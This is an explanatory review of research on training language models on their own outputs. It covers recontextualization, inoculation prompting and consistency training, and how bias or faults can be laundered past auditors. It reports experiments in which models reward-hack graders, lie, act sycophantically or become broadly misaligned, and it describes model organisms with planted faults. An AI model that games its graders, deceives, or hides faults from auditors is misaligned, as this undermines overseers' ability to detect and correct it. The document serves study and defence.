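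Ordinary training worked better than recontextualization when the lie detector caught 95 percent of lies. It cut deceptive answers from 11.2 to 4.4 percent, while recontextualization cut them to 6.0 percent. With lies counted as zero, the reward was 1.90 for ordinary training and 1.71 for recontextualization. A developer who recontextualizes because the reward might be flawed therefore gets worse results if the reward turns out to be sound.

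The method can also teach a model to disregard its prompt. At the start of the deception experiment, only 25 percent of the model's answers were deceptive, yet every training prompt told it to lie. Azarbal and colleagues point out that the model could learn from this mismatch that it doesn't follow instructions. In the team's sycophancy experiment, recontextualized models scored about 55.5 percent on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 57.6 percent after ordinary training and 60.1 percent before either kind of training. Recontextualized models are also less likely to misbehave on request, which is mostly welcome but can hamper a developer who needs the bad behavior, for instance to debug a test environment.

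### Inoculation prompting

A related method starts from flawed answers that already exist. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to short math problems so that all were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. The researchers then put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left the answers unchanged. When tested without that line, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the line used in training was "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

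Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. With the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, models still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. Training on a dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some broad misbehavior, and the same line reduced it.

In a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that passed only the visible test, often by returning the expected value. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than before training, presumably because it had learned to follow the format and write valid code. Inoculation also reduced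 agreement with wrong answers in arithmetic, reliance on an accidental pattern in restaurant reviews, and toxicity in replies to Reddit posts.

Inoculation can also be used in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic sampled and trained under the same permissive prompt, which reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic then began using the technique to train Claude.

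| Method | Source of the answers | Prompt during training |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | The model, under a good instruction | No instruction |
| Recontextualization | The model, under a discouraging or neutral prompt | A more permissive prompt |
| Inoculation on fixed data | An existing dataset that shows the fault | A request for the fault |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | The model, under a permissive prompt | The same permissive prompt |

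Azarbal's team found that using the same permissive prompt at both stages increased gaming, while MacDiarmid's team found that it reduced the broader misbehavior that gaming can cause. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes.

### Why asking for a fault could contain it

According to Wichers and colleagues, the effect occurs because a model that already cheats when the prompt tells it to has little left to learn from training on cheating answers under that prompt.

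In a simple model, the log-odds that an answer shows a fault are $g + s$, where $g$ is the model's general tendency and $s$ is the effect of the training prompt, which applies only when that prompt is present. Suppose $g$ starts at $-4$, a 1.8 percent chance of the fault without the prompt. The model is then trained on flawed data until $g + s$ reaches 2.94, a 95 percent chance of the fault. Because $g$ and $s$ affect the training answers equally, gradient descent with equal step sizes changes them by equal amounts.

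| Training prompt | $s$ before training | Fault with the prompt, before | Fault without the prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% |
| Unrelated to the fault | 0 | 1.8% | 37% |
| Requests the fault | 6 | 88% | 2.9% |

When the prompt requests the fault, the log-odds need to rise by only 0.94, and half of that goes into $g$. Recontextualization on good answers lowers the log-odds instead. If the prompt requests the fault but only 5 percent of the answers show it, the log-odds have to fall by 4.94. The general tendency then drops to 0.15 percent, well below its starting value. The prompt's effect also shrinks, from 6 to about 3.5, so the model follows the request less, which matches the drawback that Azarbal's team observed.

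Several experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues tested two nearly identical prompts, one describing a model whose code often has subtle errors and one that didn't mention errors. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. They also taught Qwen2.5-7B that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals. A prompt can evidently work through an association the model has learned, but not reliably.

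In four cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, the starting model had never learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat before training. Some of them still worked well, so elicitation can't be the whole explanation. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

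The method requires the developer to know the fault in advance, because the prompt has to name it. Longer training weakened the protection in some settings. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to produce the fault when a prompt requested it.

### Traits tied to the training prompt

In the simple model, even an unrelated prompt lowers the fault from 95 to 37 percent, because part of what the model learns comes to depend on the prompt. A useful habit that the prompt doesn't mention would weaken in the same way. A fixed training prompt can therefore make inoculation look better than it is, since removing the prompt weakens whatever the model learned from the data.

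Replications found signs of this in most of seven published set-ups. Unrelated training prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus or a made-up identity as a perfumer, suppressed some traits. For models trained on insecure code, training under one neutral system prompt and testing under another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment noticeably. In an experiment that taught French together with a playful style, a fixed prompt meant to suppress the playfulness also suppressed the French.

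One remedy is to rephrase the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that the model can't tie what it learns to particular words. This recovered most of the French, and playfulness rose only slightly. But with insecure code and reward hacking, rephrasing removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. Some of the original benefit may have come from the fixed wording. Varied wording might also make the request itself harder to learn from, and the experiments can't fully separate these explanations.

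The tying effect doesn't account for all of inoculation's success. In the experiments by Wichers's team, unrelated prompts worked much worse than prompts that requested the fault, and in the Spanish-and-capitals replication, unrelated prompts did not suppress the traits at all. A study of inoculation still needs an unrelated fixed prompt as a control and a check on whether the useful behavior survived.

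A prompt can also describe the training data too fully. If it asks for everything the answers do, including the behavior the developer wants to teach, the model has little left to learn. The fault then doesn't spread, but only because training has had little effect of any kind.

### When the fault comes back

The same account predicts that using the training prompt again will bring back the fault. Tan and colleagues noticed an odder version of this, in which a model inoculated with the "malicious, evil" line gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You write secure code".

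Dubiński and colleagues examined the problem in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with that same line. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made these models give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Another dataset contained 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models gave Hitler as their name 31 percent of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name at most 1 percent of the time without a system prompt. With the training prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Many of the models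 gave the name even when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Models trained with a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person of the twentieth century might, did so only under very similar prompts.

Varying the prompt's wording doesn't prevent this either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained with several phrasings of a prompt built around an invented word for a quarantine. Every related cue tested increased misalignment, even though none contained the invented word. Negating the prompt often failed to stop the misalignment.

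Developers can't rely on wording alone to predict which prompts will bring a fault back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activations just before it answers across the inoculated training examples, then measured how closely its activations under other prompts matched that average. They also scored how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table shows how well each measure ranked prompts by how much of the fault they brought back, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

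| Fault and model | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed on capitals because an instruction not to capitalize shares most of its words with an instruction to capitalize. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and it covers only two faults in one model family. Some test prompts also asked for bad behavior, which a model may produce on request without having been trained to. High rates under a "malicious" prompt therefore overstate what remained after inoculation unless they are compared with the untrained model's rates.

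### Where the answer came from

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had also worked on inoculation with Wichers, objected that when a recontextualized model does find a way to cheat, it does so without the permissive prompt, so there is less reason to expect training to link the cheating to that prompt.

The recontextualization team replied that the prompt that produced an answer affects the update only through the answer's content. Mallen agreed but argued that this content matters. Suppose a permissive prompt makes the model likely to cheat by method A, while a neutral prompt leads it to method B. Training on A under the permissive prompt can strengthen the effect that prompt already has. Training on B under the permissive prompt is more likely to change the model's general tendency, because that prompt did little to encourage B. In the simple model above, $s$ is large for A and small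 for B. The team accepted this as a clear explanation of how inoculation with the same prompt for generation and training might do better.

Another worry in the same exchange was about the model's reasoning. A model that cheats after being told not to may write something like "I know I'm not supposed to do this, but I'll do it anyway". That sentence stays in the training text when the instruction is changed to a permissive one. The model would then practice knowingly breaking rules, which could generalize worse than cheating with permission. According to the reply, recontextualization might be counterproductive in such cases, though its effects so far had seemed positive, and the question was under study.

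Some evidence supports Mallen's side. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's team tried rewriting finished episodes to include a prompt that allowed hacking, then fine-tuning on them. This did not prevent broader misalignment, especially on agentic tasks, whereas inoculation during sampling did. The rewritten episodes resemble recontextualized ones, but the comparison isn't exact because the training did not use online reinforcement learning.

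Dubiński and colleagues tested more directly whether the source of the answers matters. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B for confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 separately on each set, with the same request in the prompt. When the request was included again at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. Harmless prompts and prompts with the opposite request no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. In a similar experiment, training on a model's own answers reduced misalignment considerably in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Across the training sets for these two models, misalignment was higher when the model had assigned lower probability to the answers before training, as one would expect if a model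 has more to learn from improbable answers.

Including reasoning in the training data also affected misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's wrong answers was misaligned 18.4 percent of the time when the request was put back in the prompt. The rate was 3.1 percent when the training data included reasoning that explained the wrong answer as something the user wanted, and 6.3 percent when that reasoning was removed from the same data. If an innocent explanation in the text helps keep a fault from spreading, an explanation that admits to breaking a rule could plausibly help it spread, but these experiments didn't test that.

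### Removing the leftover behavior

An inoculated model behaves well without the inoculation prompt and badly with it, and consistency training needs this contrast. Gautam and colleagues used consistency training to repair inoculated versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They sampled 200 answers from each model without the inoculation prompt, then trained the model for one pass to give the same answers with the prompt present.

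Models that had learned to give dangerous advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 29 to 40 percent of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Consistency training reduced the rate to near zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partly, so the improvement didn't come just from additional training. After consistency training, at most 3 percent of answers were misaligned under paraphrases of the prompt and indirect prompts, such as one that cast the model as an extreme-sports professional talking to a friend without disclaimers.

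The repair copies whatever the model does without the prompt, including its remaining faults. In one version, the researchers started with 200 answers and kept only those that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both alignment and coherence. This removed more than a third of them, although the main test had counted almost none of the model's answers without the prompt as misaligned. Training on all 200 worked about as well by that test, but it isn't designed to detect milder flaws.

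After the repair, the models still gave misaligned answers 11 to 17 percent of the time under the "malicious, evil" prompt on some datasets. Gautam and Shah report in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* that the original models, which had never seen the harmful data, misbehaved about 60 percent of the time under that prompt. The repaired models therefore resisted it better than the originals.

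That resistance may make the model worse at following instructions. A commenter asked whether the repaired model would learn to ignore requests for bad advice, or even system prompts in general, when it should comply or openly refuse. The researchers thought it might ignore requests for harmful advice, and suggested adding an explanation of the refusal to the training targets. They also proposed checking whether the repair erases useful knowledge the model learned from the flawed data, for instance by training a model on a cybersecurity textbook that makes it misaligned, repairing it, and then testing it on the textbook's contents.

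## Whether this training can hide a bias as well as copy it

A model trained on its own answers learns their faults too. A developer can fix a fault later if it is still visible. The problem is worse if the training also removes the signs that would have led someone to notice the fault.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a developer measures how often a model shows some fault in the training context before training, in the target context, and in the training context after training. The rates below are invented.

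| Outcome | Training context, before | Target context | Training context, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault survives | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A side effect of the target context becomes the default | 3% | 12% | 12% |
| A fault grows | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Laundering | As in any row above | As in any row above | As in the same row, but the sign of the fault is gone |

A fault that survives, or a side effect that becomes the default, is inherited, because the self-targets already contained it. Amplification means that the student shows the fault at a higher rate than its teacher. The side effect here quadruples the rate that ordinary users see, but it is still inherited, because the student only matches its teacher's rate.

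Training launders a fault if people could have spotted it before training and no longer can. This can happen even if the fault's rate stays at 20 percent, whereas a rise to 30 percent isn't laundering if the fault remains easy to spot. The sign that reveals a fault might be an answer that changes when the user rewords the question, an expression of doubt, a line of working, or a sentence in the system prompt. Detection also depends on who is looking, because a developer who kept the old model and prompt can see things that an outside auditor with only the finished model can't.

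### When the gap closes but the errors stay

A model might get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong when asked without a hint, and 600 wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer. After ideal consistency training, it would get 200 wrong in both cases. This is a real improvement, because it removes the 400 mistakes the suggestion caused and reduces the gap between the error rates from 40 percentage points to zero. But the model would still get 20% of the questions wrong with either prompt.

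Whether this counts as laundering depends on whether a reviewer could have found those 200 errors by checking where the model's answers were unstable. Imagine a reviewer who asks several versions of each question, with the user suggesting different options, and rechecks every question on which the model's answer changes. All 400 of the right answers that the cue could overturn change. Suppose 150 of the 200 wrong answers also change, because the model was unsure of them.

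| | Right on the clean question | Wrong on the clean question | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, answer changes with the wording | 400 | 150 | 27% |
| Before training, answer stays the same | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| After training, answer stays the same | 800 | 200 | 20% |

Stable answers were wrong 11 percent of the time before training and are wrong 20 percent of the time after it. Anyone who treats stability as a sign of reliability will now trust more wrong answers, even though the model has improved. If wrong answers had been no more likely to change than right ones, the reviewer's test would have been useless even before training, so training would not have hidden anything.

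Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them consistently. They sampled 15 extra answers to each factual question and called an error self-consistent if every answer meant the same thing. One common detector looks for variation in meaning between samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The definition of self-consistent almost guarantees this gap, but detectors that don't rely on variation also did worse on self-consistent errors. On science questions, a classifier that reads Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

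None of these models had gone through consistency training, and the variation was between random samples rather than between wordings. The study therefore shows the downside of stable errors, but not that consistency training makes errors stable.

### A slant with no prompt to explain it

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to stay respectful and avoid heated topics. The prompt cuts insults from 8 to 1 percent of answers. But when people ask about one religious minority, it raises the share of dismissive answers from 3 to 12 percent.

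Before distillation, someone who notices the slant can delete the prompt and see the rate fall back to 3 percent. They can then find the sentence responsible by removing one at a time, even if none of them mentions the group. Context distillation moves both effects into the weights, so even with an empty prompt, the trained model insults people 1 percent of the time and dismisses questions about the minority 12 percent of the time.

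Anyone who tests for the slant can still find it, but there is no longer a prompt to read or a sentence to delete. An outsider would have no reason to connect the slant with a safety measure, and the model passes the insult test, which was the purpose of the training.

A developer could prevent much of this by keeping a record of the prompt and the original model. Such records help less when the developer distills many prompts into one model, which Snell and colleagues describe doing both all at once and one after another. A bias that came from two prompts together wouldn't show up in a test of either one alone.

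### The argument and its premises

The general case for worrying about laundering has four premises:

1. The training targets are the model's own outputs.
2. Some of those outputs are wrong or slanted.
3. Training copies them.
4. The usual check measures how well the trained model agrees with them.

If all four premises hold, a model can pass the check and still have the fault. But each premise holds fully for some projects and only partly for others.

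A prompt can bring in a lot of outside information, which the first premise leaves out. In one experiment by Snell and colleagues, a model turning questions into database queries got 0.3 percent right with no examples and 28.2 percent right with eight correct examples in its prompt. After context distillation, it got 27.9 percent right without the examples, while a model fine-tuned directly on the same eight examples got 18.9 percent. The model wrote all the training targets itself, but it could do so only because people had supplied the examples.

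The same is true of self-distillation with a worked solution, but not of counterfactual targets, for which the developer adds nothing to the prompt. People still choose the questions, cues and filters, as Irpan and colleagues point out, but they don't supply the answers.

### Filters that share the model's errors

A developer can try to deal with the second premise by discarding or rewriting bad targets before training. An answer key, or a program that runs the model's code, can catch errors that the model would miss. But the filter is often a language model, sometimes the one being trained. *TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting self-generated rewards, warns that signals drawn from a model's own answers or self-assessment may reflect its reasoning errors and so fail to reject a wrong answer that the model often gives.

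In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested how leniently models judge their own outputs. Twelve models judged whether outputs met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas or passing a hidden test of the code. For requirements that an output had failed, the researchers measured how often each judge wrongly marked them as met, then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favoritism.

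On programming problems, the ratio was 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. Four of the twelve judges showed no clear favoritism. On the simpler instructions, such as the one about commas, the effect was statistically significant for only two judges. The requirements for medical conversations were more subjective, and the reference was a vote of five models. There, both Llama 4 judges judged their own outputs more harshly than those of others.

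Other studies also find the bias in most models but not all. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels in several languages and found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found it in models trained to reason at length, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove it.

A model can favor its own work without recognizing it. If it overlooked a bug while writing a program, it may well overlook the same bug when reading the program. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions two other explanations: models may prefer familiar text, or they may rate a certain style highly and also write in it. When a model filters its own targets, bad ones get through whichever explanation is correct.

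Suppose a filter passes 30 percent of other models' wrong answers and 45 percent of its own, a ratio of 1.5. If 200 of 1,000 self-targets are wrong, the filter passes 90 of them, while an unbiased one would pass 60. If it also keeps all 800 right answers, the share of wrong targets falls from 20 to 10 percent, compared with 7 percent for the unbiased filter. Even a biased filter is therefore well worth using. But the model has already accepted the 90 wrong answers that remain, so if the developer later uses the same model to review the student, it will probably approve them again.

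When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five model families, favoritism fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The third premise, that training copies the targets, is too strong for random errors. If a model usually gets a type of question right, most of the targets for that type are right, and the student may learn the correct rule. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) works out conditions under which a student classifier correctly classifies mislabeled examples that its teacher got wrong.

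Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why this doesn't help with systematic errors. In the method they study, the model answers each question $m$ times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $\rho$. For any margin $\gamma > 0$,

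$$\rho \ge \tfrac12 + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{target wrong}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2},$$

$$\rho \le \tfrac12 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{target wrong}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

With exact probabilities in place of the bounds, the chance of a wrong target is as follows.

| Chance that one answer is right | Target from 1 answer | Vote of 15 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% wrong | 21% wrong | 2% wrong |
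| 40% | 60% wrong | 79% wrong | 98% wrong |

Taking more samples makes the target more stable in both cases, but makes it more likely to be correct only when the model was already right more often than not. The developer can't tell the two cases apart without outside information, because both produce a split of about 60 to 40. Wrong majorities are also more common on hard questions, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and those are often the questions a developer most wants the model to improve on.

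Most of the methods in the earlier sections use a single answer per question instead of a vote. A student that perfectly fits these targets reproduces the 60–40 split, so its errors become neither rarer nor more common.

A bias is almost by definition a systematic error. If a model slants its answers toward one political party, sampling more answers produces more text with the same slant. Averaging therefore protects against occasional arithmetic mistakes much better than it protects against bias.

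### Doubt that disappears

Self-distillation can remove a warning sign, such as expressions of doubt, even when every target is correct. The students that Kim and colleagues trained, for example, used words such as "wait" and "maybe" less often and solved fewer problems. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned five models on 800 of the models' own correct solutions, written without expressions of doubt. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 24 of the 30 problems to solving 13.

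Making more errors while expressing less doubt would be laundering if the doubt had tended to accompany wrong answers, but these experiments didn't measure whether it had. The errors were caught in this case because competition problems have an answer key. A person who asks such a model for advice on a legal dispute has only its confident text to judge by.

### Tests from outside

Developers rarely check only for agreement, so the fourth premise describes a careless project better than a typical one. For example, Irpan and colleagues ran MMLU after consistency training. An answer key would show 80 percent accuracy in the first worked example above and expose all 200 errors. The conclusion that a fault stays hidden therefore applies mainly to faults that outside tests don't cover.

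Some biases are of this kind. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on human-written professional biographies. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model write new biographies from the openings of real ones and trained it on the results. To test for bias, they showed it real biographies and had it choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. Their gap score measures how much the model's success rate differs between men and women in the same profession.

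| Training | Perplexity | MMLU | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written biographies | 16.1 | 42.1% | 13.2 |
| One round on its own text | 13.6 | 42.0% | 15.8 |
| Five rounds on its own text | 10.6 | 32.1% | 19.4 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Here the text was each round's training data, and after the first stage the model itself had written only about half of it. Perplexity therefore partly measured the model's agreement with itself, and it kept improving while the gender gap widened. MMLU scores showed a problem by the fifth round, but they had hardly changed after one round, when the gap had already grown.

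The evidence comes from only one very small model, and the gap often jumped by several points between rounds. In another version, the model wrote each biography after reading three real ones. The gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5, about where it started, but by then the model's MMLU accuracy was at chance. The experiment also used ordinary self-training, with the same prompt for sampling and training.

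A test for the right bias can still miss it if the test resembles the training too closely. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used a method closely related to consistency training. They fine-tuned models to judge a writer the same way whether a tweet was in Standard American English or African-American Vernacular English. This reduced average disparities when a model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold reliably when the model compared the two versions side by side, and employers who use a model to rank applicants ask it to make this kind of comparison.

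A test is also less independent if the model being tested wrote it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that a translation test favors the model that wrote the source sentences, even when that model supplied no reference translations.

### How human labels compare

Replacing self-targets with human labels doesn't remove bias. In the biography experiment, ordinary training on human-written text raised the gender gap from 10.3 to 13.2 before any training on the model's own text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research finding that reward models, which usually learn from human preferences, often give lower scores to texts in African American Language.

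Training on human feedback can hide a bias too. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback, associated only positive traits with African Americans when asked directly, but only negative traits with speakers of African American English. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke the dialect. The models trained without human feedback also had covert stereotypes, but their overt ones were less flattering, so their bias was easier to notice. These models were also older and smaller, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the feedback.

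*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after its alignment training. Explicit agreement with racist statements fell from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. When the model had to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "wallet" and "revolver", the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 percent would mean no bias. This looks as if the training amplified the bias while removing its visible sign. But with names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of the color words, the aligned model's rate was only 38.5 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model treats "black" as a color, so its safeguards about race don't take effect. Alternatively, much of the 91 percent may reflect associations with colors rather than people.

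The main advantage of human labels is that a developer can ask the annotators why they preferred one answer. The developer can also read their guidelines and look for cases where they disagreed. A model gives reasons too when asked, but those reasons may leave out what influenced its answer. For example, GPT-3.5's argument about the oil spill never mentioned the cue. The advantage of human labels is smaller when they come from anonymous contractors whose reasons nobody recorded.

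Part of the advantage comes from having several authors, and other models can provide that too. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Those were factual questions. Models may share more of their social prejudices, since they learn from much of the same text, and *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that they typically exaggerate the biases of the people who wrote it.

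## Experiments on models with known faults

It is hard to tell whether training on a model's own answers copies a bias without knowing how biased the model already was. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, therefore made 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test methods on them. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured whether each fault became more or less common.

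### Planting a fault and training on it

The study used five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. Each organism had one of four faults.

| Fault | Examples that planted it | Test | Average rate once planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 tasks solved by gaming the grading | 24 tasks with loopholes, such as a choice of lenient grader | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 pieces of risky financial advice | 56 open questions, many unrelated to money | 18% |
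| Spurious correlation | 2,019 restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" goes with a good rating | 4,279 reviews that reverse the pattern | 40% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 math problems in which the model confirms a user's right answer | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong | 78% |

The sycophancy examples only confirm right answers, but the trained models also confirmed wrong ones. Each smaller model was trained to have each fault five times, using different random seeds to vary the chance elements of training, which produced 100 organisms. The two largest models were trained only once per fault because of cost, which added eight more.

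An experiment has three phases:

1. The researchers fine-tune an ordinary model on the flawed examples.
2. The flawed model answers new prompts, and a consistency method turns its answers into training targets.
3. The researchers fine-tune the flawed model on those targets and measure the fault again.

Five of the methods differ only in how they produce the targets in the second phase:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.
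- Diverse decoding produces three answers with different procedures for choosing tokens, and a separate small ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a normal answer, one with step-by-step reasoning and one in a structured format. It keeps the normal answer if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model answer once and score its answer from 0 to 5. The score then goes in front of the answer in the training data.

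The other two are the activation-level and output-level methods, which train a model to treat a prompt with a cue as it treats the same prompt without the cue.

### Which faults shrank

Effects varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani mainly report how often a fault shrank. If training had no systematic effect, a fault should shrink in about half the runs. The last three columns give average changes in percentage points for the models with up to 20 billion parameters.

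| Fault | Runs in which it shrank | Five target-generating methods | Activation-level | Output-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 (63%) | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 (72%) | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 (50%) | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 (25%) | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but the individual counts add up to 682. The total apparently includes 80 runs for the last two methods combined, while the tables list 80 for each. ICML lists the study under an earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which fits these mixed results better than the final title.

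The activation-level and output-level methods had the largest effects. With the other methods, reward hacking shrank in only 72 of 135 runs (53 percent). But the largest effects are also the hardest to interpret, because models trained with those two methods averaged 28 and 26 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25. A model too damaged to answer exam questions may also be too damaged to cheat, and several of the reward hacking tests check for specific signs, such as a leaked password, that garbled text wouldn't contain. On the sycophancy test, the judge model had to choose "AGREED" or "CORRECTED" even when an answer did neither. Some of the contrast between the two faults could therefore come from the scoring.

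The paper's MMLU results conflict, so it is unclear how much damage these methods did. The models trained with the other five methods average about 52 percent when the results are grouped by method, but what appear to be the same 482 runs average about 33 percent when grouped by base model.

Diverse decoding stood out among the other five methods, cutting reward hacking by 27.7 points on average and by 61.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B. But the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and in about a fifth of the runs reward hacking did not decrease.

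Consistency training also made the organisms more compliant with harmful requests, a behavior it did not target. On StrongREJECT, which scores such compliance from 0 to 1 (lower is safer), their average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only the planted fault would have missed this change. (One passage in the paper's appendix has the scale reversed and describes the increase as an improvement.)

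### When picking the best answer makes a fault more common

Some of these methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a condition under which this makes a fault more common. Let $S$ be an answer's score, and let $M = 1$ if the answer is faulty and $M = 0$ otherwise. The curve

$$\eta(s) = P(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

gives the share of faulty answers among those with score $s$. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the best of $k$ answers is faulty at least as often as a random answer, and a larger $k$ can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. If $\eta$ never rises, the opposite holds.

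Suppose half of a model's answers score high, and 40 percent of those are faulty, compared with 20 percent of the rest. A random answer is then faulty 30 percent of the time. The best of $k$ answers is a high-scoring one unless all $k$ score low, which happens with probability $2^{-k}$, so its fault rate is

$$0.4\,(1 - 2^{-k}) + 0.2 \cdot 2^{-k}.$$

This gives a fault rate of 35 percent for the best of two answers and 38.75 percent for the best of four. The rate can't exceed 40 percent, the rate among high-scoring answers. If instead 20 percent of the high-scoring answers and 40 percent of the rest were faulty, the rate would be 25 percent for the best of two and 21.25 percent for the best of four.

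The general proof uses the same reasoning. The best of $k$ scores is below a given threshold only if all $k$ are. Taking more samples therefore shifts the selected score upward, and the fault rate changes along the curve.

Real curves may rise in one place and fall in another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that covers these cases as well. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selecting the best of $k$ changes the fault rate by

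$$k\,\mathrm{Cov}(M,\, U^{k-1}).$$

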